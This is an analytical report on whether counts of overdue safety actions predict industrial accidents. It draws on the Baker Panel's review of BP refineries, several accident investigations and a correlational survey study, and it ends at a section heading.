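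Hopkins illustrates the reasoning with Chinese coal mines, where he says well over 10,000 miners were dying each year. If the mines did more safety audits and the death rate stayed the same, nobody should conclude that safety had improved. A regulator can use deaths to judge safety across a whole industry, but a single site usually can't.

By this reasoning, overdue actions are a fallback for places where actual failures are rare. They still have a considerable role, because a site cannot wait for a relief valve to fail in use to learn whether it works. It has to test the valve and promptly repair any faults it finds.

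The weakness of Hopkins's order is that frequent failures may have different causes from disasters. If most leaks at a site come from badly tightened couplings, managers could stop those leaks and still leave a relief valve jammed. In Hopkins's sense, a late repair to that valve is further from an accident than a leak is, but it is a better indicator of the risk of a burst vessel. HSE's method reduces this problem by requiring separate indicators for each control system.

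At the 2012 hearing, API quoted Hopkins's conclusion that the choice between "lead" and "lag" is "ultimately of little consequence", and agreed that the point of indicators is to prevent harmful releases. But its priorities differed from his, because it presented Tiers 3 and 4 as a site's greatest opportunity to learn. Hopkins could accept this for Tier 3, which includes small leaks and other failures in use, but he would use most Tier 4 measures only where such failures were too rare to count.

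### What evidence supports the advice

HSE bases its advice on the psychologist James Reason's model, in which accidents happen when holes in several barriers line up, and on the idea that safety systems deteriorate unless somebody checks them. The guide's nine references include an accident investigation, regulations and management guidance, but none appears from its title to be a statistical comparison of sites. HSE also reports that companies using indicators were more confident that they were managing their risks and avoided discovering weaknesses through costly incidents. These are the companies' own accounts, and HSE gives no accident rates for similar companies without indicators.

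In its introduction to the 2010 edition of RP 754, API acknowledges earlier work by HSE (its guide) and CCPS (its 2008 metrics), as well as its own earlier reporting guide. The agreement between HSE, CCPS and API is therefore weaker support than three independent conclusions would be. The drafting committee expected the standard to improve safety but wrote that "the actual results can only be determined through its use".

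As further support, AIChE, the chemical engineers' institute to which CCPS belongs, points to investigations that keep finding poor safety management behind incidents and audits that keep finding the same problems. Hopkins cites research that Barry Turner published in 1978 for the claim that virtually every major accident follows warning signs that the company could have acted on. Gomez's diagram of how several weaknesses can line up and cause a release includes delayed corrective actions from equipment audits, but it is a simplified illustration of the theory.

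This is a reasonable basis for telling companies to fix known faults promptly, because the engineering argument is sound and investigators have closely examined how plants fail. But investigators start from accidents, so they seldom see the plants where similar fixes were just as late and nothing happened. Without data on those plants, nobody can calculate a risk ratio or tell from the experts' agreement whether a site with 60 overdue actions is more dangerous than one with 10.

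One of RP 754's guiding principles is that indicators should be "statistically valid" for a facility, a company or the whole industry. API says this requires a consistent definition, a minimum amount of data, a way to adjust for size, and a fairly stable group of reporting companies. These conditions make rates comparable, but an indicator can meet all of them without predicting anything. For example, the number of company cars per 200,000 hours worked would meet them if enough companies counted their cars in the same way. Overdue actions could meet them within one company that used a single definition, but not across the industry, where the definition isn't consistent.

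Gomez ended his 2012 presentation with a list of changes the CSB would press for, including using data to test how predictive different indicators are. API's survey already has much of the data needed for such a test, because companies submit the date of each event, the site's name and its hours worked. But the survey lacks each site's earlier count of overdue actions.

A rough calculation shows what such a study could detect. Suppose 100 similar refineries are split evenly between those with long overdue lists and those with short ones. The refineries with short lists average one Tier 1 event every two years, and those with long lists have a rate 50 per cent higher. Over two years, the short-list group would have about 50 events and the long-list group about 75. If list length made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance only about one time in 40. Real refineries differ in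 size, age and design, so a real study would need more data. It would also test whether overdue lists predict releases, not disasters, because a release can count as Tier 1 if it injures one worker badly enough to miss work.

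## The Baker Panel's review of BP's five US refineries

BP's five US refineries kept some of the figures needed for a statistical test, including yearly counts of overdue inspections. After an explosion at one of them, an independent panel examined those figures along with much other evidence. The panel found late safety work at every refinery (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007, *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel*).

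### The explosion at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at the Texas City refinery were restarting a unit that makes high-octane ingredients for petrol. They accidentally overfilled a distillation tower and the attached blowdown drum, a vessel for emergency discharges that vented into the open air. Flammable liquid and vapour poured onto the site and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring more than 170. All the dead were in or around temporary work trailers, the nearest of which was 121 feet (37 metres) from the release. The US Department of Energy noted in a safety advisory (DOE 2007) that the site should have cleared the area before the restart.

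Baker and colleagues summarise CSB (2005) findings that the crew should not have started the tower, because its level indicator, a level alarm and a control valve were already malfunctioning. CSB investigators found from computer records that two alarms and a level transmitter had failed in the hours before the explosion. DOE attributes such failures to lack of repair.

The drum had released flammable material in four other serious incidents since 1995, but the material never ignited. OSHA had cited a similar drum at the refinery as unsafe in 1992 but dropped the citation. In 1997 Amoco, the previous owner, replaced the drum with an identical one, although the company's standards recommended connecting it to a flare, which burns off gas safely.

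A list of overdue corrective actions might have included the broken level alarm. It could have included the drum only if someone had set a date for connecting the drum to a flare, and the trailers only if a review had already called for moving them.

### How the Panel worked

In August 2005, after two more serious incidents at Texas City, the CSB issued its first urgent recommendation. It asked BP to set up an independent panel to examine safety culture and oversight at all its US refineries: Carson in California, Cherry Point in Washington State, Texas City in Texas, Toledo in Ohio and Whiting in Indiana. BP paid for the work and appointed 11 members under James Baker, a former US Secretary of State. They included a former head of the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, a union safety specialist, a professor of system safety, a former CSB board member and retired executives from DuPont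 and ConocoPhillips.

During 2006 the Panel and its staff interviewed more than 700 people and reviewed over 340,000 pages of documents. Teams of five or six consultants spent two weeks at each refinery except Texas City, where the Panel mostly relied on an audit that BP had agreed to in a settlement with OSHA. The Panel also asked 10,298 employees and contractors to respond to 65 statements about safety culture, and 7,451 did. Payne and colleagues later reused some of these statements in their research.

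The Panel acknowledged the limits of this evidence. Its charter barred it from apportioning blame or repeating the CSB's search for the causes of the explosion. It could not compel anyone to produce documents, and nobody gave evidence under oath. The consultants checked samples of equipment and moved on once they had found a deficiency, so they did not count all the late work. The Panel also had no similar data from other companies and could not judge whether BP was better or worse than its competitors.

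### Late inspections at every refinery

At the Panel's request, BP supplied the number of overdue inspections at each refinery. The table gives the totals at the end of each year before the explosion.

| Refinery | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | Unit for late pipe inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carson | 956 | 799 | 1,099 | 746 | 431 | Whole piping system |
| Cherry Point | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Whole piping system |
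| Texas City | 8,050 | 2,297 | 2,105 | 1,641 | 1,788 | Single measuring point |
| Toledo | no data | no data | no data | 5,644 | 996 | Single measuring point |
| Whiting | no data | 386 | 619 | 510 | 945 | Whole piping system |

The number of late pipe inspections depends heavily on whether a refinery counts piping systems or the points where inspectors measure wall thickness, because one system can have thousands of points. Whiting tracked both. At the end of 2004, it had 945 late inspections counted by system and about 60,000 counted by point. BP later found that Whiting's database had miscounted late pipe inspections, and BP gave the Panel inconsistent figures on three occasions.

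The zeros at Cherry Point are doubtful too. In July 2002, BP's own auditors found 89 relief valves, 37 tanks and 81 pressure vessels overdue for inspection there. The refinery might have caught up by December, but the Panel's consultants found more late inspections in 2006, and weaknesses in how the refinery tracked them. Baker and colleagues questioned whether the figures were valid.

BP audited each refinery about every three years, and the same problems kept returning. Nine of the 11 audits the Panel reviewed included a finding about inspection and testing.

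| Refinery | Earlier audit | Later audit |
|---|---|---|
| Carson | 2002: 650 relief valves and 62 vessels overdue | 2005: 134 relief valves and 166 vessels overdue |
| Cherry Point | 2002: 89 relief valves, 37 tanks and 81 vessels overdue | 2005: three high-priority recommendations from 2002 still open |
| Texas City | 2001: "a large number" of tests overdue on several types of equipment | 2004: similar finding, again without numbers |
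| Toledo | 2001: 44 relief valves overdue | 2004: 54 relief valves and 77 personnel protection monitors overdue |
| Whiting | 2001: more than 10% of relief valves overdue | 2003: 100 relief valves and 534 critical alarm components overdue |

Audit findings can stay the same while the amount of overdue work changes. Carson cut its overdue relief valves by almost four-fifths between audits while its overdue vessels more than doubled, yet the auditors' findings were almost identical. The reduction in overdue valves was worthwhile. If each valve jams once in 50 years on average, as in the earlier example, testing 650 valves a year late would leave about 13 more jammed by the end of that year than testing on time.

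Baker and colleagues acknowledged that BP put significant effort into correcting deficiencies and often corrected them promptly. They also accepted that the late items might be a small share of the total. Whiting's 2003 audit found that between 90.6 and 99.8 per cent of its vessels, tanks, furnaces and piping were up to date, depending on the type. But the Panel pointed out that a refinery can inspect nearly everything on time and still have a catastrophe, which is a reason to doubt that the overall percentage is a good measure of the risk.

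The Panel thought that BP was not fixing the reasons why corrective actions became overdue. Refineries would make a concerted effort to clear their overdue items, but because the causes remained, the list grew again before the next audit. A manager who looked at the figures just after one of these efforts would have thought the refinery was doing better than it was.

### Actions that were closed on paper

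The records of corrective actions had similar problems. In 2005 Carson had about 200 open actions from hazard studies. Some were more than eight years old, but only three were officially overdue. The consultants also found that Carson closed actions from compliance audits once someone had written a plan, without waiting for anyone to carry it out.

In 2002, auditors told the Cherry Point refinery to test the fire-water systems in two units. The 2005 auditors found that nobody had done so. The refinery had closed the finding "with intent of compliance—not actual compliance". Baker and colleagues believed that this happened at several refineries because nobody independent of the site checked that the work was finished. BP's auditors checked only at the next audit, about three years later.

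At Texas City, auditors in 2001 found that 9 per cent of all recommendations from hazard studies were still open and that 15 per cent of those were overdue. The overdue ones were only about 1.4 per cent of all recommendations, but some of the open ones dated from 1993. When another auditor visited in 2006, eight of the refinery's 29 operating units had open safety actions from hazard studies that were more than two years old. Toledo had seven such actions that were ten years old in 2004, and Whiting had 738 overdue work orders from inspections in 2006.

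After an internal audit in 2004, the BP division that ran the refineries promised to eliminate its "significant backlog of overdue action items" by 1 April 2005. The explosion came nine days before that deadline. In mid-2005 BP's refining business still had 2,378 open actions, and almost 32 per cent of them, or about 750, were past their target dates.

### BP had the figures before the explosion

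Between 2001 and 2003 BP increased its monitoring of late inspections, unfinished actions and releases. In mid-2003 its central safety staff told the board committee responsible for safety that they would track the percentage of inspections that were overdue and the number of releases. Their next annual report to the committee had neither figure. It gave injury rates and the number of major incidents instead.

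The late inspections were therefore visible without a new measuring system, but the count might not have alarmed anyone at Texas City. It fell by 15 per cent between the end of 2002 and the end of 2004, and it was far below the 8,050 of 2000, although the refinery may not have counted the same things every year. In the last year before the explosion it rose by 9 per cent, because increases for vessels, from 548 to 696, and tanks, from 9 to 342, outweighed a fall in late relief-valve tests from 565 to 263.

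The number of releases was a clearer warning. Texas City reported 399 in 2002, 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004, an increase of 52 per cent in two years. Better reporting might explain part of the increase. Hopkins would still tell managers to track actual failures in a case like this, because they were frequent.

Baker and colleagues write that figures from individual refineries suggested deteriorating safety in 2002–2004. Their numerical examples are the growing numbers of releases at Toledo and overdue inspections at Whiting. For Texas City, the refinery that exploded, they cite reports about the condition of the plant rather than figures.

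### How merging the figures hid the differences

Each refinery manager sent an annual safety report to BP's refining business. The refining business combined the results from its refineries worldwide into one report for the Refining and Marketing division, without separate figures for each refinery. The division combined this report with those from its other businesses and sent the result to the chief executive's office. The central safety staff then prepared a summary for the board committee.

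BP's own figures for the five US refineries add up to 8,541 overdue inspections at the end of 2003 and 4,160 at the end of 2004. Toledo's count fell by 4,648, more than the whole decrease, while the count rose by 9 per cent at Texas City and by 85 per cent at Whiting. An executive who saw only the totals would have concluded that the problem had halved and missed the two increases. The total was also meaningless, because it added single measuring points at some refineries to whole piping systems at others.

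BP shared audit findings even less widely. The final reports went to managers and safety staff at the audited refinery, but not to the vice-president responsible for safety and technology across the division. BP did not review the past audits of its US refineries together for common problems until 2006.

Merging the figures was probably only one reason the warnings had no effect. The Panel concluded that executives either did not receive information about individual refineries or did not respond to it effectively. They certainly received some of it, because the annual reports to the board committee described particular incidents at Texas City. Separate figures would have let executives see where late work was increasing, but the executives would still have had to treat the increase as important.

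### Five weak refineries and one catastrophe

All five refineries had late inspections and unfinished actions, but only Texas City had a catastrophe. Texas City also had the most overdue inspections in the table at the end of 2004, but it was by far the largest of the five, so its high count is weak evidence that overdue inspections predict accidents. Per 100 employees and contractors, Toledo had 133 overdue inspections, Whiting 47, Texas City 39, Carson 28 and Cherry Point none. The staffing figures date from the Panel's 2006 survey, so these rates are not exact for 2004, but Toledo's lead is too large for that to matter much.

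The same adjustment removes most of the difference in releases. Texas City's 607 releases in 2004 and Toledo's 99 in 2005 both come to about 13 per 100 workers. Toledo did have a fatal fire, which CSB's *Investigation Digest* (2025) connects with Texas City, but it happened too many years later to count as predicted by these figures.

Even a perfect ranking would prove little, because an explosion equally likely at all five refineries would have a one in five chance of happening at the one with the most overdue inspections. Whether a failure becomes a disaster also depends on luck. BP's Grangemouth complex had three serious incidents within two weeks in 2000, after years in which many recommendations from maintenance reviews had gone unfulfilled. Nobody was seriously hurt, which HSE attributed to "good fortune".

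The Panel did not test whether overdue corrective actions predict accidents, and its evidence would not have allowed it to. It studied five refineries owned by one company, the refineries counted late work in different ways, and there was no comparison group with little late work. The Panel also began its work after the Texas City explosion, and it acknowledged the advantage of hindsight when it judged BP's earlier reports. Its review is a diagnosis by experienced people with unusually good access to a company's records, and it makes a strong case that late safety work was chronic across BP's US refineries and that many of BP's figures for it were unreliable.

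The argument that timely repairs would have prevented the Texas City explosion relies on the CSB's findings about the tower's instruments, not on the Panel's counts. The Panel wrote that nobody knows whether BP could have prevented the explosion by making more thorough changes after the Grangemouth incidents.

### What the Panel recommended

Baker and colleagues nevertheless told BP to use late work as a warning sign. They recommended a combined set of leading and lagging indicators for refinery managers, executives and the board. They also asked BP to work with the CSB, industry and unions on a common set of indicators for all refineries and chemical plants. The CSB's own recommendation took up this aim, which led to API's RP 754.

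They considered the percentage of equipment overdue for inspection a useful leading indicator because it relates to both the condition of the equipment and how well managers oversee it. They cautioned that such indicators are "not absolutely predictive".

The Panel wanted BP to set reasonable deadlines for corrective actions and make sure that refineries met them. It said that refining managers should receive regular reports on all open actions, including those from audits, hazard studies, near misses and inspections, and that BP should report overdue actions to its executives and the board. The Panel also recommended that the board hire an independent monitor for at least five years to report on BP's progress.

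Sending overdue counts to the board gives refineries a stronger reason to keep them low, either by doing the work or by closing actions before it is done. BP told the Panel that a new central audit group, with about half its auditors hired from outside the company, would check that refineries had completed the actions from its audits. The group would also report late actions to senior managers, up to the chief executive. Such checks would have made it harder for Cherry Point to close its fire-water finding without testing the water.

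## Investigations of other accidents: what had been left undone

A count of overdue actions can warn of a particular accident only if the work that would have prevented it is recorded as an action and is late. Investigators often find that somebody had known about the problem for years, but a known problem doesn't always become an overdue action. The neglected work had a different history in each of four accidents between 2010 and 2022.

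| Accident | Safety work that people had not done | What had happened to it | Effect on an overdue count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | 390 maintenance jobs on a drilling rig | The crew was late with it | Raised it |
| Chevron Richmond, 2012 | Measuring or replacing every piece of a corroding pipe | Planners had rejected it | None |
| Williams Geismar, 2013 | Pressure protection for an idle vessel | Somebody had marked it complete | None after January 2010 |
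| BP-Husky Toledo, 2022 | Keeping flammable liquid out of a gas vessel | Nobody had assigned it | None |

### A rig with 390 overdue jobs

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst out of a well in the Gulf of Mexico while the crew of the Deepwater Horizon was completing it. The explosions and fire killed 11 people and sank the rig, which BP was leasing from Transocean.

BP had audited the rig seven months earlier, and the U.S. Coast Guard (2011) later attached the audit to its own report. At a federal hearing covered in the Los Angeles Times' *Gulf oil spill* (2010), BP's lawyer quoted the audit's finding that 390 jobs were overdue, amounting to 3,545 hours of work, which the auditors considered excessive. Claims Journal (2010), citing the Sunday Times, reported that all the jobs were more than a month late. Some involved parts of the blowout preventer, the device on top of the well that should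 seal it in an emergency. The jobs averaged about nine hours each, and ten technicians working 12-hour shifts could have finished them all in a month.

It is hard to show that the late jobs caused the disaster, even though the audit looks like a clear warning. The blowout began because the crew had not sealed the well properly, and sealing a well is drilling work, not rig maintenance. The National Commission that investigated the spill for the US president blamed missteps, oversights and a general failure of management. According to the Miami Herald's (2010) summary of BP's own investigation, the first sign of trouble came at 8:58 p.m. and nobody acted to control the flow until 9:41.

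Overdue maintenance could have affected what happened next. Gas reached the engine rooms through the ventilation system, and the engines probably ignited it. The blowout preventer should then have closed automatically, but critical components weren't working. The preventer was also on the overdue list, which suggests a connection, but it has many parts, and the late work may not have involved the ones that failed. The total of 390 isn't enough to prove the connection. An investigator would have to match a late job to a component that failed and show that doing the job would have prevented the failure.

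The total may also have been falling. Neftegaz.RU's *BP Listed 390 Problems on Gulf Rig* reports that Transocean said it had dealt with 90 per cent of the audit's recommendations a month before the explosion. Transocean was defending itself at the time, and a recommendation isn't the same as a maintenance job. But if the claim was roughly right, a manager waiting for the overdue count to rise would have seen it fall until the day of the blowout.

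The late jobs could have been a useful warning sign even if doing them on time would not have stopped the blowout. In a confidential survey in the weeks before the explosion, some workers said that equipment was unreliable because drilling took priority over planned maintenance. Many also feared reprisals for reporting mistakes, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' summary of a New York Times article. These answers fit the idea that managers' priorities can cause both late work and accidents.

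### Inspections that planners turned down

On 6 August 2012 a pipe burst at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, and hot oil formed a vapour cloud around 19 employees. The cloud caught fire about two minutes later, just after 18 of them had escaped. The last, a firefighter in a fire engine, got out through the flames in his protective clothing. About 15,000 people from nearby communities sought medical treatment. Nobody died, but the fire could easily have killed all 19, so it counts as a major accident.

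Sulphur compounds in the oil had corroded the pipe. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015) explains that carbon steel containing very little silicon can corrode up to 16 times as fast as steel containing more. The piece that burst was 52 inches (1.3 metres) long and contained 0.01 per cent silicon. The elbow joint next to it contained 0.16 per cent and was much less worn. A good measurement on one piece therefore reveals little about the next, so inspectors have to measure every piece to find the weak ones.

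ISHN, a safety trade magazine, reports that before the fire, Chevron's specialists recommended at least six times between 2002 and 2011 that the company inspect the pipe more closely or replace it with a better alloy. In 2002 an inspector found corrosion in the piece that later burst. Company guidelines required the inspector to record it in separate notes rather than the main inspection database, and nobody inspected that piece again. In 2009 Chevron's metallurgists warned the refineries that this kind of corrosion tends to make pipes burst without leaking first. They asked for measurements of every piece in the most vulnerable lines, which included this pipe.

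The pipe replacement never became overdue because it was never accepted as an action with a due date. It required a shutdown, and a planning group decided which jobs to include in each one. For the 2011 shutdown, the group was to refuse pipe replacements unless the pipe would otherwise force a shutdown or a cut in output within five years. The available measurements, mainly from high-silicon pieces, indicated that the pipe would last until 2016. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board notes that the planners rejected work for lack of data even when the purpose of the work was to collect that data.

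Chevron did approve one recommendation to fit the pipe with experimental monitoring bracelets. Workers put them on a short stretch that did not include the weak piece, and the readings were unreliable. Nobody then measured every piece by hand, which was needed to address the original concern.

Chevron also lowered the thickness at which the pipe would need attention. In 2011 inspectors predicted that its wall would thin below the alert level of 0.14 inches before the 2016 shutdown. An engineer had calculated that a small section could safely go down to 0.036 inches, and an inspector mistakenly applied this figure to the whole line. The refinery reduced the alert level to 0.10 inches and scheduled the replacement for 2016, which had much the same effect as a deferral. The pipe burst about four years before its replacement was due.

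Managers at Chevron's Richmond refinery tracked many kinds of overdue work on an online dashboard. Of its 26 safety indicators, 12 counted overdue items, including inspections, hazard-study actions and relief-valve tests. The managers reviewed the dashboard every week, and the results affected their performance reviews. But it did not cover the metallurgists' recommendations, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2017) noted that Chevron had no formal process for making sure each refinery carried them out.

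The Board believes that adding these recommendations to the dashboard could have brought them to managers' attention. This is plausible, since no appeal brought the planners' decisions to anyone senior. But the new indicator would have had to include recommendations the planners had rejected. If it had covered only accepted work with a due date, the pipe would have been missing there as well.

After the fire, Chevron measured all 4,600 vulnerable pieces of pipe in the unit and found four that were corroding faster than their neighbours. Any of the four might eventually have burst. If the refinery had listed every missing measurement as an overdue inspection, more than 99.8 per cent of the entries would have concerned pipe without this problem. The alarming length of the list would have given almost no indication of how many pieces were about to fail.

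### An action marked complete

Somebody at the Cherry Point refinery closed an action knowing that the work was not done, whereas staff at the Williams chemical plant in Geismar, Louisiana, seem to have believed that they had done theirs.

The plant had a distillation column with two reboilers, heat exchangers in which hot water boils liquid propane. The reboilers were originally always open to the column, so the relief valve on top of the column protected them too. In 2001 Williams installed shut-off valves so that workers could clean one reboiler while the other kept running. Closing these valves cut the idle reboiler off from the relief valve. If propane got into it and somebody turned on the hot water, the propane would expand with no way to escape.

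A hazard-study team noticed the danger in 2006 and recommended locking open at least one valve on each reboiler. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Williams Geismar Olefins Plant Reboiler Rupture and Fire* (2016), the action tracking system listed the recommendation as "Complete" from January 2010, but workers had locked open only the valve on the reboiler in use. The idle reboiler, which was the one in danger, remained shut off.

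Williams missed two more chances to find the mistake, both times because it relied on its own records. In 2008 an outside engineer warned by email that the reboilers lacked protection. Williams assigned no new action because it thought the action from 2006 would fix the problem. In 2011 the next hazard-study team relied on the tracking system and recorded locked-open valves on both reboilers as a safeguard, but nobody checked the equipment. The team also asked for an updated drawing. The employee who handled the request saw that the plant's list required a lock only on the reboiler in use, and added a note to the drawing to match. Managers then approved that action as complete too.

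By 13 June 2013 one reboiler had been idle for 16 months, and propane had leaked or flowed into it without anyone noticing. A supervisor investigating a drop in water flow probably opened its hot-water valves. The reboiler exploded about three minutes later. Two employees died, and 167 people reported injuries.

The action from 2006 might have been on an overdue list for some time before 2010, but it could not have been on one during the last 41 months before the explosion. A manager would have seen the count fall by one in January 2010, although the idle reboiler was just as dangerous as before.

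The original safety review also had a bigger problem than lateness. Williams approved its review of the new valves in April 2001, about six weeks after the unit's shutdown ended, although the law required approval before the change. But the reviewers answered that the valves did not need to be locked open and that the existing operating procedures were adequate. The reboiler would have been no safer if they had given the same answers on time.

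Even the intended fix was fairly weak. The Board cites CCPS guidance that suggests assuming valve locks of this kind will fail one time in ten when needed, compared with one in 100 for a relief valve. By this guidance, fitting each reboiler with its own relief valve, as Williams did after the explosion, was about a tenth as likely to fail when needed. Either fix would close the action, so a count of overdue actions doesn't distinguish between them.

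### Problems that never became actions

An incident investigation cannot add to the list of overdue corrective actions if it recommends none. In 2019, during a refinery-wide upset at Toledo, Ohio, naphtha, a flammable liquid, began filling a vessel that normally held only fuel gas. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2024) found that BP's investigators recognised warning signs of a catastrophe but assigned no action to keep naphtha out of the vessel.

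The vessel filled with naphtha again on 20 September 2022. The control-room operators had received 3,712 alarms over nearly 12 hours, far more than they could deal with. Several employees had instructions to drain the vessel as fast as they could. Two of them, brothers, released the liquid onto the ground, perhaps believing it was mostly water. The vapour ignited and killed them both.

If BP had assigned an action in 2019 and missed the deadline, the refinery's overdue count would have been higher and its managers would have had at least one reminder of the danger. The Board lists four safety issues behind the fire: preventing overflow, managing abnormal situations, excessive alarms and learning from incidents. Late inspection is not one of them, so the fire is poor evidence that Toledo's many overdue inspections in 2004 were a warning.

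A regulator's indicators can also miss a serious problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a deep cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The plant's official performance indicators had given no warning. The case is evidence that a plant can score well on standard indicators while a vital barrier corrodes, if none of the indicators depends on the condition of that barrier. It is not direct evidence about overdue counts, because the indicators measured things like unplanned shutdowns and the availability of safety systems.

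### How often maintenance appears in accident reports

Findings from reviews of many accidents are less likely to depend on one unusual plant. Okoh and Haugen (2014) linked maintenance to 44 per cent of 183 major accidents. Maintenance in their review includes work that crews did on time but badly, as it does in the 17 Norwegian investigations that Metcalfe and colleagues reread.

Metcalfe and colleagues also recorded which parts of maintenance management contributed to each incident, and an incident could involve several. Goals and requirements contributed to 16 of the 17 serious incidents, more than any other part, while carrying out the work contributed to only two. In the 18 smaller hydrocarbon leaks that they linked to maintenance, goals and requirements contributed to one and carrying out the work to 13. (The 13 comes from the table of results, but the discussion later in the paper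 gives 15.) Metcalfe and colleagues suggest that leaks tend to occur during maintenance activities, such as work on valves or with temporary hoses.

None of the review's eight categories is for late work, so its figures don't give the share of incidents that involved an overdue action. That share could be higher than the 44 per cent, because some corrective actions, such as rewriting an emergency procedure, have nothing to do with maintenance.

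### Why accidents alone cannot show prediction

Suppose there are 1,000 similar plants and ten of them have a major accident in one year. (This rate is unrealistically high to keep the numbers simple.) Investigators find overdue repairs on safety equipment at eight of the ten. Whether this is strong evidence that overdue repairs predict accidents depends on how common overdue repairs are across all 1,000 plants.

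| Plants with overdue repairs | Accident rate at these plants | Accident rate at the others | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 of 1,000 | 8 in 400 (2%) | 2 in 600 (0.33%) | 6 |
| 800 of 1,000 | 8 in 800 (1%) | 2 in 200 (1%) | 1 |
| 900 of 1,000 | 8 in 900 (0.9%) | 2 in 100 (2%) | 0.4 |

The ten investigation reports would be the same in every row. In the first row, overdue repairs are a strong warning sign. In the second, they are useless as a warning sign, and in the third, plants with overdue repairs are safer, perhaps because they inspect more thoroughly. Finding out which row is correct requires counting the overdue repairs at the 990 plants that had no accident. The reports leave those plants out, a problem researchers call selection on the outcome because the accident determines which plants enter the sample.

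The sample may be misleading even about the plants in it. The Chevron investigators spent more than two years on one fire, with access to internal emails, meeting records and metallurgical samples. A search that thorough would probably find neglected safety work at almost any old refinery. In support of this, the Baker Panel found late work at all five of BP's US refineries.

Hindsight is a further difficulty. After a pipe bursts, investigators know to search ten years of records for that pipe, and six recommendations about it stand out. Before the fire, planners had to consider them alongside all the other requests for limited shutdown time. Nobody has counted how many of the requests that Richmond's planners rejected were for equipment that still works.

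Hindsight is a bigger problem for some warnings than for others. In 2009, before the fire, Chevron's metallurgists had already described the type of corrosion, the pipes at risk, how they would probably fail and the inspection that would find the weak pieces. The count of 390 overdue jobs on the Deepwater Horizon contains no such information, and it would have seemed just as relevant if the rig had suffered an engine-room fire or a crane collapse instead of a blowout.

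Researchers could correct for much of this without studying all 1,000 plants. They could match each plant that had an accident with several similar plants that did not, and compare their records from the same date. The people who read the records should not know which plants had accidents. If 80 per cent of the accident plants and 40 per cent of the others had overdue repairs, the odds of having overdue repairs would be 4 to 1 in the first group and 2 to 3 in the second. Dividing the first odds by the second gives 6, which is close to the risk ratio when accidents are rare. The first row of the table shows the same situation.

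### What one well-investigated accident can prove

A single case can establish what would have prevented that accident. Replacing the whole line at Richmond in 2011 would have removed the piece that burst. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board also described how that replacement could have come about. If the refinery had used the industry's default minimum thickness of 0.11 inches, it would have predicted that the pipe had less than ten years left. The planners should then have discussed replacing it, and they might have agreed. The first part of this argument is close to certain, but the last part is a guess about what the planners would have decided.

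A plant with no overdue actions can still be unsafe. The missing protection at Geismar had been recorded as complete, and the problem at Toledo had never become an action. These cases don't show how often this happens, but they do show three places to look for serious dangers that a list of overdue actions would miss: rejected recommendations, closed actions, and incident investigations that led to no action.

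Regulators would have to ask for this information specifically. After the Richmond fire, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board asked Chevron to report leading and lagging indicators to the authorities for all its California refineries. If Chevron had sent the figures on its dashboard, the authorities would have learned nothing about the rejected work on the pipe. The Board gave California more precise advice, which was that refineries should have experts review how each process could damage its equipment, and should report whether they had carried out the experts' recommendations.

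The Board advises companies to check the equipment itself before accepting that a closed action is complete. At Geismar, this would have meant looking for a lock on the idle reboiler's valve.

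## Studies that compare safety measures with later incidents at company sites

A company with dozens of sites can compare those that had accidents with those that did not, which an accident investigator usually cannot do. *Leading and lagging* (Payne, Bergman and colleagues, 2010) compared employees' opinions about safety at 62 sites of one company with the incidents at those sites. Two of the survey statements are relevant to late work, but the researchers did not count overdue actions.

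### A survey at 62 sites

The company was a large multinational manufacturer that handled hazardous chemicals. In 2007 it invited about 16,000 employees to complete an online survey, and 8,198 employees from 82 sites responded. Payne and colleagues could match answers to incident records at 62 sites, which left 7,728 employees.

Employees rated 12 statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The company's safety staff wrote most of the statements, but two came from the Baker Panel's survey of BP's refineries, including one that health and safety problems "are promptly corrected in my work area". Another statement was that the site had systems to prevent "large backlogs". The average site scored 4.0 for prompt correction and 3.5 for preventing backlogs.

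The researchers then counted each site's incidents in the year before and the year after the survey. The company sorted incidents into environmental impacts (such as spills and breaches of permit limits), fires or explosions, and property damage. It also graded them by severity, from learning events and near misses up to Levels 1, 2 and 3.

For each statement and each kind of incident, Payne and colleagues calculated a correlation, r, which ranges from −1 to 1. A negative r means that sites with better scores had fewer incidents, and an r of 0 means there was no such pattern. With 62 sites, a correlation stronger than about 0.25 in either direction is statistically significant, meaning chance alone would produce one that strong less than 5 per cent of the time. The table gives the correlations for three of the statements, and † marks the significant ones.

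| Incidents in the year before / after the survey | Prompt correction | Systems prevent backlogs | Good housekeeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 environmental | −0.21 / −0.23 | −0.11 / −0.14 | −0.26† / −0.28† |
| Level 2 environmental | −0.27† / −0.29† | −0.29† / −0.25 | −0.28† / −0.42† |
| Level 1 fire or explosion | −0.35† / −0.34† | −0.23 / −0.17 | −0.40† / −0.44† |
| Level 2 fire or explosion | −0.16 / −0.05 | −0.11 / −0.03 | −0.34† / −0.08 |
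| Level 1 property damage | −0.17 / −0.14 | 0.00 / −0.03 | −0.29† / −0.24 |
| Level 2 property damage | −0.09 / 0.07 | −0.06 / 0.09 | −0.16 / 0.11 |

Sites whose employees reported prompt correction had fewer Level 2 environmental incidents and fewer Level 1 fires in the following year, but the connection was modest. A correlation of −0.34 accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation between sites in the number of small fires. If both measures followed a bell curve, the survey score would correctly predict whether a site would have more or fewer fires than the typical site about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

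The statement about backlogs correlated significantly with earlier Level 2 environmental incidents but not with any type of later incident. For Level 2 environmental incidents, the correlation was −0.29 for the year before and −0.25 for the year after, which falls just short of significance. These correlations are too close to show that opinions about backlogs reflect past incidents better than they forecast future ones.

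Payne and colleagues nevertheless list preventing backlogs among three "particularly important" indicators and tell managers they must do it. The advice may be good, but the survey is weak evidence for it.

### Mostly small incidents

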